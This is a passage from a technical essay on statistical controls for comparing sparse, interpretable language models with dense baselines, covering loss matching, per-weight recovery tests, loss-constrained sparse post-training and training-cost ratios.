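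Matching pretraining loss also deserves more attention than usual, because circuit size doesn't consistently rise or fall with loss. Gao and colleagues found that training on more tokens lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. Making the model bigger with the same number of nonzero weights also lowered the loss, but made the circuits smaller. A researcher who estimated the slope from checkpoints would get the opposite sign from one who used model sizes, so neither could safely correct for a quality gap.

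They plot circuit size against pretraining loss for many models to avoid relying on one matched pair. The capability–interpretability frontier consists of the models that no other model beats on both measures. Allowing fewer nonzero weights moves a model along the frontier to smaller circuits and higher loss, while increasing total model size improves the whole frontier. Readers can compare two families of models at any loss, and a conclusion that holds along the whole curve doesn't depend on matching two models exactly.

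When each point on a frontier is a single run, lucky runs are more likely to end up on it, so a family with more runs has an advantage even if it is no better. This doesn't matter when the difference is 16-fold, but an improvement of a few percent might only reflect more runs.

Gao and colleagues did use different seeds as a baseline in one comparison. The token-by-token losses of sparse and dense models were strongly correlated, about as strongly as those of dense models trained with different seeds. Sparse and dense models therefore have high losses on roughly the same tokens, which makes it less likely that they reached the same average loss by learning quite different things. Their losses could still differ greatly on individual tokens.

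Some of their evidence doesn't need a quality control. They studied one circuit by hand and worked out that the model judges how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. A long list should therefore dilute that signal and make the model close a nested list incorrectly. The model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar capability. This result directly supports their explanation of the circuit, and a difference in loss between two recipes could not account for it.

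### Testing one weight at a time

A circuit explains what some weights do for one task, but the same weights may do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore tested single weights over a model's whole training distribution. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model for up to 100 short programs that state when the weight matters. To score a program $f$, they restored the weight only at the tokens it picks out and computed

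$$\mathrm{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

where $L_0$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss with the weight restored where $f$ applies. If removing a weight raises the loss from 2.0000 to 2.0010 and restoring it at the chosen tokens brings the loss down to 2.0002, recovery is 0.8.

A weight counts as interpretable if recovery is at least 0.75 and restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most 0.25. The program may pick out no more than half of all tokens, because a program that picked out every token would otherwise score well on recovery. The strictest version of the test requires the result to hold reliably over ten further samples of text.

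| Model | Text used to write the program (%) | New text (%) | Ten new samples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, same stories and architecture | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, Pythia with 70 million parameters | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Only the two models in the middle, which Drori trained, differ in little besides sparsity. The sparse model's share of interpretable weights is 1.6 times the dense model's on the text used to write the programs, and 6.4 times on the strictest test. The ratio rises because many of the dense models' successes were luck. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim estimate that 85 to 90% of the spread in scores among a sparse model's weights reflects real differences between them, compared with 47% for Pythia. An unreliable score can hide most of a difference, as accuracy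 on a small test set can.

All these percentages are shares of nonzero weights, so "more interpretable" here means a higher share of interpretable weights, not a larger number. About 98% of the sparse story model's weights are zero. If both story models have the same total number of weights, about $0.02 \times 9.6\% = 0.19\%$ of the sparse model's weights are both nonzero and interpretable, compared with 1.5% of the dense model's. The dense model would then have nearly eight times as many interpretable weights. It also has far more weights that nobody can explain, which is the better argument for the sparse model.

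Model quality is the weak point of this comparison. The published table of losses covers only the two sparse models, so it doesn't show that the dense models match them in quality. The dense story model probably predicts text better, since its weights are unrestricted. A difference in quality would explain the result only if better networks had fewer interpretable weights, which is worth checking because longer training has been found to enlarge circuits. Evaluating the dense story model on the same stories would provide a loss to compare.

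This experiment again has one network per recipe, and the published errors cover only which weights were sampled. If all four networks came from one distribution, both sparse ones would outrank both dense ones one time in six, so the order is weak evidence, and the size of the gap is better evidence. The difference between 9.6% and 1.5% would be insignificant only if the between-run standard deviation were above 2.9 points, about twice the dense model's rate. Absolute rates vary by up to about 30 points depending on which language model writes the programs, but the order of the four networks was the same for all four language models tested.

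### Constraining the loss during training

Instead of searching for a dense network with the right loss, researchers can make the loss part of the training objective. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, started from two finished models, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and OLMo with 7 billion, and trained them further to use fewer attention links. They gave every link between two tokens a gate, which is open or closed at random with a probability that the model learns. A closed gate stops all information flow along that link. The training problem is

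$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathrm{E}|A_l| \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad L \le L^*$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\mathrm{E}|A_l|$ is the expected number of open gates in layer $l$, and $L^*$ is the highest loss allowed. In practice they solve

$$\max_{\lambda > 0}\,\min_\theta \left[\sum_l \mathrm{E}|A_l| + \lambda\,(L - L^*)\right]$$

by alternating between the weights and the multiplier $\lambda$, which here has nothing to do with weight decay. When the loss is above $L^*$, $\lambda$ grows and training concentrates on prediction. When the loss is below $L^*$, $\lambda$ shrinks and more gates close. The pressure towards sparsity thus increases until it starts to cost more than the permitted loss.

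The researchers choose the allowed quality gap in advance, much like an equivalence margin. Draye and colleagues limited the loss to 3.50 nats for GPT-2, which started at 3.48, and to 2.29 for OLMo, which started at 2.25. Both models finished within 0.01 nats of the limit. The researchers describe this as keeping the original loss, but the 0.02 nats allowed for GPT-2 is a small loss of quality, about eleven times the between-run standard deviation of the steadiest recipes described earlier.

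The sparse versions used only 0.22% and 0.44% of their attention links. On several tasks, accounting for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer required 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer attention heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links in the sparse versions than in the originals. On one copying task, 9 heads were enough in the sparse GPT-2, compared with 61 in the original. The reduction in heads is more informative, because a model that uses so few links will almost inevitably need fewer of them for any task.

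The small rise in loss can't plausibly explain these results. To explain even the weakest one, a loss increase of at most 0.05 nats would have to cut the number of heads in a circuit by more than a quarter. The other reductions would require an even larger effect per nat.

The design also controls for the luck of pretraining, because each sparse model shares its entire pretraining run with the model it is compared to, as in the paired experiment by Sellam and colleagues. Post-training is still random, including the gates, and other starting models might respond differently. Draye and colleagues appear to have post-trained each of the two models once, and their error bands show variation across 20 prompts. Because only one side of each comparison is random, a 1.4-fold reduction would be insignificant if repeated post-training changed the number of heads by about 19%, while a 4.5-fold reduction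 could still be significant if the number varied by more than a factor of two.

But the sparse model has also trained for longer than the original. In the chess experiment described earlier, extra training alone accounted for more than a quarter of the apparent gain. The natural control is to train the original for the same number of extra steps with the gates left open.

A limit on average loss also protects only what the average measures. Draye and colleagues trained GPT-2 on sequences of 64 tokens (512 for OLMo), so the GPT-2 loss limit does not cover text where a useful clue lies hundreds of tokens back, which is where missing attention links might do the most harm. They found that also penalising divergence between the old and new models' predictions helps keep behaviour unchanged. This penalty is a stricter control than equal loss because two models with equal loss can still predict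 different tokens and differ in their usefulness for later tasks.

### Putting a price on the gap

The remaining approach is to report how much more compute it takes to train the interpretable network to the same quality. Gao and colleagues put this at 100 to 1,000 times as much for their weight-sparse models. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, estimate 8 to 14 times for their design at 1.3 billion parameters.

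The "parity" in the name of their ParityTransformer refers to whether a count of bits is even or odd, not to equal quality. Before each MLP layer, the model rewrites its internal vector as a combination of a few entries from a very large, fixed dictionary. A simple rule based on bit counts generates the entries as they are needed, so the chip never stores or loads the dictionary. The MLP layer receives only the chosen entries, so researchers who study them are studying what the layer uses. A sparse autoencoder trained afterwards doesn't guarantee this.

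Mack and colleagues trained their models on 20 billion tokens and matched them with dense models of the same size that stopped training much earlier. Their models took longer to train because they needed more tokens to reach a given loss and more time per token. The total slowdown is the product of these two factors.

| Model | Loss, sparse / dense | Token ratio | Time ratio | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
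| 1.3 billion parameters, two levels | 2.808 / 2.828 | 6.7 | 1.22 | 8.2 |
| 205 million parameters, two levels | 3.158 / 3.135 | 9.4 | 1.47 | 13.8 |
| 205 million parameters, three levels | 3.133 / 3.135 | 9.4 | 2.06 | 19.4 |

The lower end of the published range matches the large model, and the upper end seems to come from the small one. The small model with three levels (stages in the search for dictionary entries) lies outside the range. For the two-level design at 1.3 billion parameters, "about 8 times" better summarizes the measurements.

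Run-to-run variance barely affects this total. If we assume that doubling the training text lowers the dense model's loss by 0.2 nats, the 0.02-nat mismatch in the first row is a tenth of a doubling, or about 7% of the tokens, and would move the total from 8.2 to about 7.6. A between-run standard deviation of 0.01 nats would change it by half as much. One run of each model is enough to show that the total is several times higher.

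A larger uncertainty is whether the ratio stays the same with more training. Training of the large dense model stopped after 3 billion tokens, only 2.3 per parameter, when its loss was probably still falling fast. If the sparse design levels off at a higher loss than the dense one, the ratio grows without limit as the target loss gets lower.

Stopping the dense model early also complicates the structural comparisons, because it was trained on less than a sixth of the text. In one test of whether internal features can identify the documents behind a planted behaviour, a sparse model trained on 20 billion tokens generally did better than the same model after 10 billion, so training time affects at least one of the properties under study. A dense model trained on all 20 billion tokens would serve the same purpose here as Korznikov and colleagues' width-matched network.

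The structural results are mixed, and some of the differences are small. Mack and colleagues compared their dictionary entries with sparse autoencoders trained on the dense model. On sparse probing, which tests how well a few features can identify a concept, their model scored 0.802 and the better autoencoder 0.786. There was apparently only one run per recipe, so a between-run standard deviation of 0.006 would make that difference statistically insignificant. Their 1% loss margin is about 0.028 nats. At a slope of 0.9 per nat, it could account for 0.025, which is more than the whole difference. The autoencoders scored higher on automated interpretability, with 0.859 and 0.891 against 0.796. Only the near absence of feature absorption, in which a specific feature suppresses a more general one, looks too pronounced to be due to chance.

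### Which comparison to use

Each of these designs holds one thing equal and lets another vary. The last column of the table gives the between-run standard deviation above which the structural difference would no longer be significant, assuming normally distributed results.

| Comparison | What still differs | Structural difference | Break-even standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues, loss-matched | Eightfold width | 0.866 against 0.605 | 0.094 |
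| Korznikov and colleagues, width-matched | About 0.12 nats of loss | 0.866 against 0.667 | 0.072 |
| Gao and colleagues | Training cost | 16-fold smaller circuits | A factor of 2.7 |
| Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, story models | Loss, by an unknown amount | 9.6% against 1.5% | 2.9 points |
| Draye and colleagues | Extra training, 0.02 to 0.04 nats | 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads | A factor of 1.2 to 2.2 |
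| Mack and colleagues, sparse probing | 6.7-fold training text | 0.802 against 0.786 | 0.006 |

None of these studies seems to have trained its main networks more than once. In most of them, the direction of the result is probably still right, because sparsity changes internal structure far more than a different seed plausibly could. But without repeated runs, the size of the effect is less certain, and the weakest results are inconclusive.

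Matching on loss suits studies that can achieve the match by varying something harmless, and a second baseline can show whether the change was harmless. A loss constraint is better when researchers start from a finished model, if they also train a control without the sparsity penalty. Fixing the task loss makes sense for circuits because their size is meaningless unless we know how well they work. Someone choosing an architecture needs to know the tradeoff between sparsity and quality, but reporting it does not separate the effect of quality from that of the design. All the matched versions are still open to the objection that quality is partly a result of the training recipe.

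The team with the new optimizer has an easier task than any of these groups because it can train the standard network for longer. If doubling the training text lowers the loss by 0.2 nats, closing a gap of 0.015 nats takes only about 5% more text. Such a small change in training time is unlikely to alter the interpretability score much by itself. The team could score the standard network both before and after the extra 5%, which would give it one baseline with equal data and one with equal loss for little more compute than a single training run.
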